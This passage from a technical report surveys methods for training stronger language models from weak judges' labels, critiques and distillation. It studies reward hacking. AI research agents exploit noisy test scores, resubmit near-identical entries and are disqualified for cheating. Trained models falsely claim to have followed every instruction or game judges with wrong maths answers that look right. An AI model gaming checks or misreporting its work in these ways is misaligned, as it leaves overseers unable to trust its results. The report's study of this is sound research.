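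### Copied mistakes

When the judge was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on chat preferences often rose and then fell well before the end of a single pass over the data. The student had seen each example at most once, so it was learning the judge's recurring errors rather than memorising individual labels.

Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on chat preferences and 0.15 on the language datasets, but finding that moment requires correct labels. On the language datasets, stopping when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out examples gave only about a third of the gain.

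They measured copying more directly by counting how often the student and judge agreed. With plain training, the agreement rate was often noticeably higher than the judge's accuracy. If a judge is right on 70 of 100 examples and the student agrees with it on 80, at least 10 of those agreements must be on the judge's mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models cannot easily reproduce other models' errors from limited data. This may not hold for human judges' errors, because a language model pretrained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people think, including what they get wrong.

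To test how much the kind of error matters, they made labels with the same error rate but different mistakes. In one experiment, they used simple classifiers and gave the judge only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the judge exactly, and it hardly improved on the judge. When they replaced the judge's errors with random ones, the student did much better than its labels. In another experiment, all the wrong labels were on the longest examples, and the student learned this pattern much faster than it learned a real weak model's errors.

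The most extreme test added the judge's verdict to the text of every example, so the student could simply copy it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Something similar could happen in instruction following whenever the student can predict the verdict from a feature of the response. For example, if the judge believes every response that claims all 40 product descriptions are translated, the student could predict the verdict from that claim alone.

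### The confidence loss

If a student copies too much, one remedy is to make it trust its own verdicts more. Burns and colleagues did this by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = (1 − *α*) × CE(student, judge) + *α* × CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's prediction moves away from the target. The student's own verdict is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and *α* sets the weight on that verdict. Minimising this loss is the same as training on a blend of the two targets.

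For example, suppose the judge gives a criterion a 0.4 chance of being met, while the student gives it 0.9, which rounds to 1. With *α* at 0.75, the new target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, which changes the label from "probably not met" to "probably met". The calculation would also reinforce the student's prediction if the student were wrong, so the method needs a student that is already right more than half the time when it disagrees with the judge.

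*α* starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training. The student therefore learns the task from the judge before its own verdicts have much influence. The final value of *α* is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

With the smallest judge and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The students copied fewer of the judge's mistakes, and in some of the best cases they matched the correct answers more closely than their training labels. The confidence loss helped little or did slight harm when judge and student were close in size. It also failed almost completely in the test that included the judge's verdict in the text, where average PGR was 0.046.

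The rounding threshold in this loss would need adjusting for verdicts on single criteria. The researchers balanced their language datasets and set the threshold so that exactly half the examples in each batch counted as 1. Criteria are far from balanced, and in MCJudgeBench models met 85% of them. With an even split, at least 35 of every 100 criteria would get the wrong target from the student's own verdict. Burns and colleagues recommend using the weak judge's predictions to estimate the share that should count as 1, but weak judges tend to approve too much, so this estimate would probably be too high. A sample of expert verdicts would give a better estimate.

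Comparisons between two responses avoid this problem, because a developer can order the responses randomly so that the better one comes first half the time.

### Smaller steps, more text and a few correct labels

When the judge is much weaker than the student, a developer can train models of intermediate size between them. The judge labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels new data for a larger one, and so on up to the student. With two intermediate models, this clearly improved results on chess, where training the student directly on the judge's labels had worked well only when the two were close in size. It helped slightly on the language datasets and not at all on chat preferences, where a smaller size gap had not improved results.

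A round of training without any verdicts did help on chat preferences. The strong model first learned to predict the text of the conversations, including the responses people had rejected, and only then trained on the weak labels. The first step is meant to make the model represent the features of chat responses more prominently, so that weak labels can bring them out more easily. PGR rose by about 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training.

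Stopping at the best moment brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but choosing that moment again used correct labels. People or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the student may also have learned from better writing than the weak judge could have provided.

Another experiment suggests a way to use a limited number of expert labels. The researchers used correct labels to train a simple classifier to read the answer from the strong model's internal activity. On some of the language datasets, the classifier was right 72% of the time with the base model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had thus made the correct answer easier to read from the model's internal activity, even where the model's own output was still wrong. A simple classifier generally needs fewer examples than a large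 model, so a developer might train the strong model on many weak labels and the classifier on a few expert ones. The experiment didn't establish how few would be enough.

A simpler method is to train only on the labels the judge is most confident in. Keeping the most confident 5% to 20% helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but the benefit disappeared once 70% to 80% were correct. At that accuracy, the discarded examples would have helped the student more than cleaner labels did.

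### Replications with open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the judge and Llama 3 8B as the student. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that had a gap to recover, so the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models.

The improvements replicated less well. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at this size, so this doesn't contradict their result. EleutherAI tried having the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, and removing the 10% of labels that conflicted most with the strong model's internal activity, but neither helped consistently.

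EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything these models can do on such tasks. It also concludes that developers need a set of trusted answers to check whether a student has generalised in the right direction, because results varied so much between datasets.

Le, Cao and colleagues (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026) trained reward models for chat preferences on six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Judges with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters supervised students with 8 billion. The judges had learned from correct labels and were at most 5.3 percentage points behind the ceiling, so they were not very weak. In one case the gap was under a tenth of a point, which is too small for PGR to be meaningful.

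The student trained plainly beat its judge in 9 of 12 combinations of model family and dataset, and the student trained with the confidence loss did so in 7. Many of these differences were under two points.

A reward model will also have to handle requests unlike those it trained on, so Le and colleagues tested each student on the other datasets of the same type. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each Llama model picked the preferred response. All of these models were trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset.

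| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, plain training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, confidence loss | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Student, anchored | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Ceiling | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The confidence loss made the student worse than its judge on HelpSteer3 but much better on the other two datasets. A developer who tested only on familiar requests, like those in HelpSteer3, would have rejected the loss.

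"Anchored" refers to the researchers' own method, which keeps an unchanged copy of the strong model during training and penalises the student when its internal activity on the same response drifts too far from the copy's. The weak labels can still change the student's verdicts, but they are less likely to overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. An anchored student beat its judge on familiar requests in 11 of the 12 combinations and tied in the other. It still failed to beat its judge on some unfamiliar requests. For example, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points worse than its judge on Anthropic Helpful.

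They then separated the effect of weak labels from the effect of changing datasets. On unfamiliar data, plainly trained students were on average 6.4 points behind a strong model trained on correct labels from that data. Students trained on correct labels from their own dataset would still have been 5.2 points behind, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.2 points. Anchoring reduced the weak labels' share to 0.2 points. At least when the judge is nearly as good as the student could be, collecting labels on a wider range of requests may therefore be more useful than making each label more accurate.

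Le and colleagues also had their Llama students choose the best of four responses, which is closer to how a developer would use a reward model. Anchored students picked the top response 2.2 percentage points more often than plainly trained ones. Le and colleagues did not train a model against the students' scores, leaving that to future work.

### Methods found by agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents searched for better training methods. The judge was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Both models trained on comparisons from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also included two other preference benchmarks.

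Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including plain training on weak labels and training the student to write critiques for the judge. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy started from a different rough direction, and the copies shared their findings and code.

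Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs between 0.62 and 0.93. The one called EM Posterior, which scored 0.78, estimates when the judge is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels before training:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which response is better, using several wordings and both orders. Its answers give a starting probability for each comparison.
2. Estimate the judge's error rates, which can vary with how confident the judge was, how firm and stable the strong model's answers were, and whether the two agreed.
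3. Combine the starting probability with the judge's label, giving the label less weight where the judge seems unreliable.
4. Train the student on these corrected labels. Then use its predictions to estimate the error rates again, and repeat.

To see how the third step works, suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the judge prefers B. For comparisons like this one, the estimated error rates suggest that the judge picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 50% of the time when A is better. The judge's choice then contains little information. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

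(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 77%.

If the judge were reliable here, picking B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% of the time when A is better, the chance that A is better would fall to 31%, and the corrected label would favour B.

The method estimates the error rates without any correct labels, by looking for the rates that best explain the judge's labels given the strong model's predictions. It therefore can't detect a mistake that both models make. If the judge and the strong model both accept false claims of completion, their agreement will look like good evidence that the claims are true.

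Overlap Density, which scored 0.75, throws out half the examples instead of correcting them. It mainly keeps those whose label fits the strong model's internal representation, for instance by checking whether examples that the model represents as similar have the same label. This resembles the theory by Lang and colleagues in which correctly labelled neighbours outweigh wrong labels, and it should work well against scattered errors. But a systematic error could pass this check. If the judge approves every response that claims to be complete, the strong model may represent these responses as similar, and they would all have the same wrong label.

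### How far the 0.97 can be trusted

The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on judging maths solutions and code, allowing changes only to their settings. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its judge on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's verdicts from before training, which were much poorer for code.

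EM Posterior ran into a similar difficulty on Claude Sonnet 4, where the half-point gain was within the noise. On Anthropic's own comparison data, the untrained model's preferences were too faint to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B, and they think that letting it reason first might have worked better. (Anthropic's summary calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as EM Posterior, which was not the highest scorer.)

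The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They learned something about the test set from every score, even when they weren't extracting individual labels. In an extreme case, one agent trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point, kept the copy with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation. Some of the improvement from this process is luck and won't recur on new data. Capping submissions prevented this only when the cap was very strict, around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

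Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught cheating, and the strong result on maths suggests that at least one method works beyond the test set. Even so, 0.97 is probably higher than the best method would score on new chat preferences. The researchers' 0.23 came from far fewer attempts, so the comparison between people and agents is also uneven.

Other teams have seen agents exploit noisy scores in the same way. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, describes one case in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. An agent concluded that differences in its hidden test score were mostly noise, then submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row to try for a lucky score.

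A follow-up with better safeguards, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used agents to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small models. The agents never saw the test examples, a separate model checked their code for shortcuts, and one benchmark stayed hidden from them throughout. On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The scores came from public benchmarks rather than a weak judge, so the study shows how to run such a search more reliably, but not whether the methods for learning from weak labels are reliable.

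### Instruction following on its own

In 2023, Burns and colleagues suggested that a practical milestone would be to train GPT-4 to follow instructions with supervision only from a GPT-3-level model. Later experiments have come close to this but haven't quite tested it. Chat preferences reflect tone, accuracy and length as well as instruction following. RewardBench 2, one of the test sets in Anthropic's experiment, has a section on precise instruction following, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues report only overall scores.

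*Instructions are all you need* (2025) is the nearest work on instruction following alone, but it does not involve a weak judge. It trains models with self-supervised reinforcement learning. An eight-billion-parameter model gained 6.1 points on AgentIF, which tests instruction following in agent tasks, and 7.3 on MultiChallenge, which tests it in longer conversations. Neither kind of task was in the training data. This suggests that such models can follow instructions better than they usually do, but it provides no evidence about learning from a judge's mistaken labels.

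Researchers could set up a direct test fairly easily by taking requests with rules that a program can check, such as those in IFBench, and having a small model judge the responses without the program. A strong model would train on the small model's verdicts, and the program would supply the ground truth for the final comparison. Researchers could then test the same strong model on criteria that depend on meaning, using verdicts from people. The results should be reported as balanced accuracy because models meet most criteria.

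An experiment would need to compare the trained judge with the same strong model prompted to judge without this training. Today's leading models are already good at judging whether a response meets given criteria, partly because people have trained them to follow instructions. If the experiment starts from such a model, a good result may come more from that earlier training than from the weak labels. Starting from a base model would avoid this problem and would be closer to the situation where nobody can supply better labels.

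## Training the strong model to follow instructions with weak feedback

A developer can also skip the intermediate judge and use the weak judge's feedback to change the strong model's behaviour directly. For the lease summary, the judge might pick the better of two summaries, mark each criterion as met or not met, or write a comment such as "You left out the rent." Researchers have trained models with each kind of feedback, but the judges varied widely in how weak they actually were, and nearly every study used human labels or correct answers at some stage.

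### Preference labels from a very small judge

In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used a judge with 125 million parameters to label pairs of responses for student models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses.

1. Fine-tune the small model on the replies people preferred in one part of the data, then train it on their choices between pairs.
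2. Have it pick a reply in each of the remaining pairs, for which the researchers hide people's choices.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on the replies the small model picked.
4. Train the strong model on the small model's choices between pairs.

The training on pairs uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It scores a reply *y* by how much more likely the model has become to write it:

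*r*(*y*) = *β* log(*π*(*y*) / *π*_ref(*y*)),

where *π* is the model's current probability of writing *y*, *π*_ref is its probability before DPO began, and *β* sets the scale. These scores go into the same formula that reward models use to predict the judge's choice. With *β* at 1, a model that has become twice as likely to write reply A and half as likely to write reply B predicts an 80% chance that the judge prefers A. Training changes the model until such predictions fit the labels. The small judge picks replies with the same score, choosing whichever one its own training made more likely.

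This takes little work, because the replies already exist and the judge reads each pair once. The strong model doesn't have to write anything during training.

A large reward model scored the students' replies. At every size, students trained on the tiny judge's labels did about as well as, or better than, students trained on people's choices. Judges with 1.3 and 8 billion parameters gave similar results. GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained for the task, was a slightly worse judge than the tiny model.

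Tao and Li then split the judge's labels by whether people had made the same choice, and trained the 1.3-billion-parameter student on each part.

| Labels used | Agreement with people | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | | 2.2 |
| All the judge's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Only those that match people's choices | 100% | 4.78 |
| Only those that contradict people's choices | 0% | 4.01 |

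Training on labels that always contradicted people's choices still produced about two thirds of the gain. Tao and Li point to errors in the human labels. For example, when a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits, the small judge chose a reply that named kale and broccoli, while people chose one that only asked whether the user meant nutrients. The reward model scored the small judge's choice higher in 44.3% of the disagreements.

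That can't be the whole explanation, because on average the reward model scored the contradicting picks slightly lower than the rejected replies. If the comparisons had determined the result, this training should have made the student worse. The third step is a likelier source of the gain. The student began as a base model, and fine-tuning it on almost any sensible reply teaches it to answer like an assistant. Much of the improvement may therefore not have needed a judge.

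There are other reasons for caution. The judge learned from people's choices, although about 6,000 labelled pairs were nearly enough. The models are old, and the labels record general helpfulness rather than whether a reply met each requirement. Models also did the scoring, and GPT-4 compared the two kinds of student on only 100 prompts. It found them about equal, but a sample that small could miss a difference of several points.

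Burns and colleagues found that weak labels recovered little of the performance gap on chat preferences, which seems to conflict with this. Tao and Li argue that accuracy at predicting noisy human choices is a poor measure and that reply quality matters more. Both can be true, since a student can learn to write better replies without getting much better at predicting which ones people pick.

Unreliable comparisons also cause problems for DPO. A developer can hold the model close to its starting point, which limits the damage from wrong labels but also limits what the model can learn. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) proposes using the comparisons to repair the training examples instead. When the judge prefers a model-written answer to the original example, the developer replaces the example with that answer, then retrains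 the model from scratch on the improved set. This method did better than DPO both when simulated weak judges made the comparisons and when people short of time did.

### Rewards from a rubric

A preference doesn't show which requirement the model missed. Rubrics can make the feedback more specific, and He and colleagues, who built AdvancedIF, used them to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Their method, Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), starts with three copies of Maverick and trains each for a different job.

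The first copy writes rubrics. Training it on thousands of expert-written rubrics raised the F1 score for how well its criteria matched the experts' from 0.639 to 0.790.

The second copy is the judge. It first learned to imitate experts' verdicts and reasons on about 5,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts then rewarded it for the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. Its F1 against expert verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after imitation and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning, about level with o3-mini at 0.723.

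The third copy is the model that learns to follow instructions. It responds to requests written by people, and the judge checks each response against the generated rubric. Training maximises

average reward − *β* × KL(model, original model).

The reward is 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, so the second term discourages large changes in behaviour.

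In early runs, the model learned to claim in its responses that it had followed all the instructions. The researchers therefore added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the response contain no odd artefacts, such as long self-evaluations, and that it not stop partway through. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, complex single requests | 60.7% | 66.4% |
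| AdvancedIF, instructions from earlier turns | 51.0% | 56.4% |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 42.4% | 51.5% |
| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4% | 58.1% |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 37.4% | 40.3% |
| IFEval | 89.9% | 90.0% |

The average score on AdvancedIF rose by 6.7 points. The judge for that benchmark and MultiChallenge was o3-mini, which was not used to compute the reward, so the gain isn't limited to higher scores from the training judge.

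However, RIFL does not test a weak judge. Its judge was as large as the model it trained and learned to judge from experts who could check the responses themselves. The untrained Maverick judge, with an F1 of 0.515, is closer to a weak judge. He and colleagues found that the model gamed this judge more readily than the trained judge, but they support this with examples and give no scores for models trained against each judge.

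They compared three kinds of reward. If a response meets seven of eight criteria, the all-or-nothing reward is 0, the fractional reward is 0.875, and a hybrid that averages the two is about 0.44.

| Reward | Complex requests | Earlier turns | System prompts | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Fractional | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Hybrid | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 55.7% |

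The hybrid's three scores actually average 52.8%, so it may have done worst rather than second best. Two figures in the fractional row may also have been swapped, because every other model in the paper does better on single requests than on instructions from earlier turns. The all-or-nothing reward still scores highest, but AdvancedIF only passes responses that meet every criterion, which favours a reward with the same rule. He and colleagues suggest that partial credit may also let more of the judge's mistakes into the reward.

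An all-or-nothing reward works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. Maverick passed about half of AdvancedIF before training. Given eight attempts at each request, a model that passes only 2% of the time would fail all eight on about 85% of requests and learn nothing from those requests. Partial credit makes more sense for such a model, at least early in training.

### Rubric judges smaller than the model

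Xie and colleagues did use a smaller judge, a classifier that reads verdicts from a small model's internal activity. It supplied the reward for a four-billion-parameter base model answering science questions. GPT-4o scored the trained models against the rubrics from 0 to 1. The base model scored 0.232 before training.

| Judge | F1 against GPT-4o on fixed answers | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
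| 0.6B, classifier | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B, classifier | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B, classifier | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B, classifier | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with the most accurate judge produced the worst model. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and rewards each one by how it compares with the others. The larger classifiers gave many answers scores near the maximum, which left few differences to learn from. This may explain the result. The explanation is unproven, but it suggests also checking before training whether the judge's scores separate good and bad answers to the same request.

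The small classifier also spent less time judging, 2.3 hours compared with 25 hours for the 8B model's written verdicts. But the whole run with written verdicts took only 26% longer, because much of the judging happened in parallel.

GPT-4o, a stronger model, labelled the 500 responses used to train the small judge, at a cost of about $2.43. It also scored the final models, so some of the gain could reflect GPT-4o's preferences. Two other checks support the result. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's in 72 of 100 cases. The trained model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, also rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

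*VerIF* (2025) reports a similar result for instruction following. A seven-billion-parameter judge learned from 130,000 critiques and verdicts by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. Models trained with this judge did nearly as well as models trained with QwQ-32B as the judge, and the small judge runs on a single GPU. Without this training, the small judge gave higher rewards at the start, but they rose little afterwards. A judge that gives undeserved credit from the start would produce this pattern, because it leaves the model little reward to gain.

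How the developer uses the judge can matter more than the judge's size. *ACE-RL* (2025) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write long texts. The model scored 71.3 on the WritingBench benchmark when a 4B judge checked specific constraints, compared with 61.3 when an 8B judge gave overall scores. Both judges were larger than the model they trained, so the result supports splitting up the judge's task but doesn't show that a weaker judge can train a stronger model.

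### Critiques for the strong model

A judge that can't reliably decide whether a response meets the request may still give useful criticism of it. Jin and colleagues improved the IFEval score of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, by having it revise its answers using critiques from Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

To see how much critique quality mattered, the researchers collected critiques from up to 16 attempts at the same request and reused them. Where such critiques existed, the "best" had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" had done the reverse.

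| What Phi-4 had to work with | Correct on IFEval |
|---|---|
| Request only, one attempt | 61.6% |
| Request only, either of two attempts correct | 68.0% |
| "Worst" critique | 68.3% |
| Random critique of one of its attempts | 71.3% |
| Critique of this answer | 72.1% |
| "Best" critique | 73.8% |

Even the worst critiques beat no critique by nearly seven points. A random critique, often written about a different answer, was almost as good as one written about the actual answer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rereading the request rather than from the problems Phi-4-mini identified.

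Having two tries doesn't explain all of the gain from revision, since revision beat two fresh attempts even when success on either one counted. The experiment didn't test revision without a critique. Kumar and colleagues tested this with other models on IFEval's requests, and simply telling the model to revise worked nearly as well as giving it an informed judge's report.

Revising every answer takes two extra steps each time someone uses the model. Jin and colleagues therefore trained Phi-4 to behave as if it had read the critique:

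1. Phi-4 answers each training request eight times, and Phi-4-mini criticises every answer.
2. Phi-4 revises its answers. A critique stays in the training data only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
3. One copy of Phi-4 sees the request and the critique and acts as the teacher. Another copy, the student, sees only the request.
4. Both copies go through the original answer word by word, and training moves the student's probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's.
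5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

For each position in the answer, the loss is

KL(student without critique, teacher with critique) = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is the student's probability for a possible next word, *q* is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the possible words. Take a request for a letter without commas. After "Dear Ms Ortiz", the student gives a comma an 80% chance and a line break 20%. The teacher, which has read "The request forbids commas", gives them 10% and 90%. The loss is about 1.36. If training lowers the student's probability of a comma to 30%, the loss falls to about 0.15. The student thus gets feedback on every word, where a rubric reward is a single number for the whole response.

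Phi-4's score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% without any critique at test time. During training, the score reached 68.1% early on, fell to 64.8% and then recovered. The researchers tracked it on the IFEval test set, but picking the best checkpoint made little difference because the last one also scored 68.7%. Accuracy on science questions rose less steadily, from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%.

The second step is the main obstacle to using this with a weak judge, because the filter depends on knowing whether the revised answer is correct. A program can check that for IFEval-style rules, but then a developer could use the program's result as a reward and do without the critic. For a lease summary, somebody would have to judge the revised version, which is the problem the critique was supposed to avoid. Without the filter, misleading critiques would get into the training data, and Jin and colleagues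 found that such critiques reduce the benefit.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Every training request needs eight answers, eight critiques and eight revisions in each round, whereas the tiny preference judge only had to read two existing replies.

### Passing on what a small model learned

A small model can also help by passing on what it learned in training. In *on-policy distillation*, a student writes a response and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word. This works well with a stronger teacher, but a weaker one can make the student worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model that solved 56.7% of the problems in a mathematics competition to imitate a 1.5B model that solved 51.3%. The larger model's score fell to about 50%.

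They then used only what reinforcement learning had changed in the small model. The student's reward for each word is

log(small model's probability after training / its probability before).

If training raised the small model's probability of continuing with "check" from 10% to 30%, the reward for that word is log 3, or about 1.1. A word that became less likely gets a negative reward. Tao and Li's judge used the same score, apart from the scale, to choose between finished replies. Here, each word gets a score as the strong model writes. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) had already used the change that preference training makes in a small model to align a larger one.

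With this reward and a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, the 7B model reached 63.1%. The transfer took about four hours on eight GPUs. In a separate compute comparison, training the small model with reinforcement learning took 160 hours on 32 GPUs, and training the 7B model directly took 320 hours.

Two related methods use the small model differently. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu et al., 2026) adds the difference between two small models' predictions to the strong model's predictions, then trains the strong model to match the result. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae et al., 2026) keeps ordinary reinforcement learning on the strong model but amplifies the part of each update that lies along the direction of the small model's change, whether that part points the same way or the opposite way. The 8B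 student reached its 4B teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates, but the method still needs an automatic check of every answer.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, logic and code. Yu and colleagues also tested instruction following, on a model trained only on mathematics. Its score on IFBench was 26.3% before training, 25.9% after imitating the small model and 27.0% with their method. IFBench has 300 prompts, so their method's gain of 0.7 points is about two prompts. At most, this suggests that the transfer didn't damage instruction following.

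The approach could still help train models to follow instructions. A weak judge may be able to catch a small model's mistakes but not a large model's, so a developer could train the small model on the judge's verdicts and transfer the change to the large one. But this would transfer everything that training changed. If the small model learned to claim that unfinished work was complete, the large model would get a reward for doing the same.

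The reward also becomes less reliable when the strong model writes text to which both versions of the small model assign low probability. In some of Feng and colleagues' runs, a higher reward coincided with lower accuracy. In one test, training on responses of up to 6,000 tokens gave 45.6% accuracy, while stopping at 2,000 gave 48.8%, perhaps because the small models' guidance was poor later in the response.

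A developer can try such guidance before paying for training. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026) applies the difference between two small models to an unchanged strong model as it writes. *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) never changes the strong model and has a small model take turns with it in writing out the reasoning. On 128 reasoning questions, a 4B model alone got 81.2% right. An untrained 1.7B partner lowered this to 79.7%, and a partner trained to help raised it to 82.8%. Each difference is only two questions, and the method requires running both models every time.

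### Choosing a method

These experiments used different models, data and scorers, so the sizes of their gains don't show which method is best. The choice of method depends more on what the judge can do reliably.

If a program can check a requirement, that part of the reward should come from the program, along with a check that the response is still useful. For requirements that depend on meaning, rubric rewards are the best-supported option, provided the judge catches most unmet criteria in the strong model's own responses. If the judge misses too many, a few thousand expert verdicts may be more useful for training the judge than as labels for training the strong model. In RIFL, training on expert verdicts raised the judge's F1 by more than 0.2.

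Preferences are useful when the purpose of a request is hard to write down as criteria. It helps to start from a model that already answers like an assistant, because any further gain is then more likely to come from the judge's choices. Critiques are useful when the judge notices problems but can't reach a reliable verdict, though a developer should first check that they improve responses more than simply telling the model to revise. Transfer from a small model makes most sense when reinforcement learning on the large one costs too much.

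Reinforcement learning against a weak judge also needs a stopping point. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every model trained against judges that didn't reason before scoring ended up gaming them, and larger judges only delayed it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, within one model family, models tended to game weaker judges sooner. Stronger models may need to stop training earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), with judges that reasoned before scoring, an 8B model's quality peaked around step 130 and a 4B model's around step 320, while smaller models were still near their best at the end of training. A stopping point that worked for a small model could therefore be much too late for a large one, so the developer needs to set aside some expert verdicts to check the large model during training.

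A developer can also combine these methods. For example, if a critic points out that a lease summary leaves out the rent increase, the developer can add the increase to that request's rubric, so that later summaries lose the reward if they omit it.

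## Noticing and limiting the gaming of the judge

Training on a judge's verdicts works like a search for responses the judge approves, including those it approves by mistake. If the model happens to write one of these, the reward makes similar responses more likely.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tests a way to predict which trick for fooling the judge a model will learn first. It multiplies how often the model already uses each trick by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and calls the product the trick's *exposure*. The model in the paper wrote 256 responses per training step. If 2% of those use a trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the trick is rewarded about three times per step. A trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 1% of responses is rewarded about 2.3 times per step, so the model should learn the more common trick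 sooner.

The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems against seven different judges. The model learned to game the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick it adopted was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would game it. The model gamed a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but it gamed the less accurate judge from which that one was made (93.3%) in only one of three.

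Gaming occurred only on hard problems. GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same problem. In a group of eight, a rewarded response gets a boost of about 2.5 if it is the only one rewarded, but about 0.5 if six are. Training therefore reinforces a trick most strongly on problems where honest attempts usually fail.

The experiment provides little evidence about how often gaming arises naturally. Only 19 of about 175,000 responses from the original model used any of the tricks, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning examples. The judges could also see the correct answer, which a real overseer may not have.

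### Rising reward and falling quality

The usual sign of gaming is that the judge's score keeps rising while a better measure of quality stalls or falls. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tracked both on grade-school maths. When a half-billion-parameter model was trained against one three-billion-parameter judge, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. With the worst judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Both judges were larger than the model, so gaming doesn't require a weaker judge.

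The wrong answers can look ordinary. A seven-billion-parameter judge accepted one in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A developer skimming a few such answers would probably think training was going well.

Even correct answers can mislead a developer who checks only the training responses. The accuracy of these responses rose in 11 of the 12 settings. In the four settings the study examined more closely, this was mostly because the model's random samples became more like the answer that was already most likely. On new problems, the accuracy of the model's most likely answer hardly changed. The check therefore needs to include requests that are not in the training data.

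The judge's written explanations can also hint at gaming, and checking them takes less effort. In the maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the solver learned to game the judge, and the judge's checking became more superficial. Gaming started sooner when the judge was asked to compare two solutions instead of assessing one.

### Credits that better judges reject

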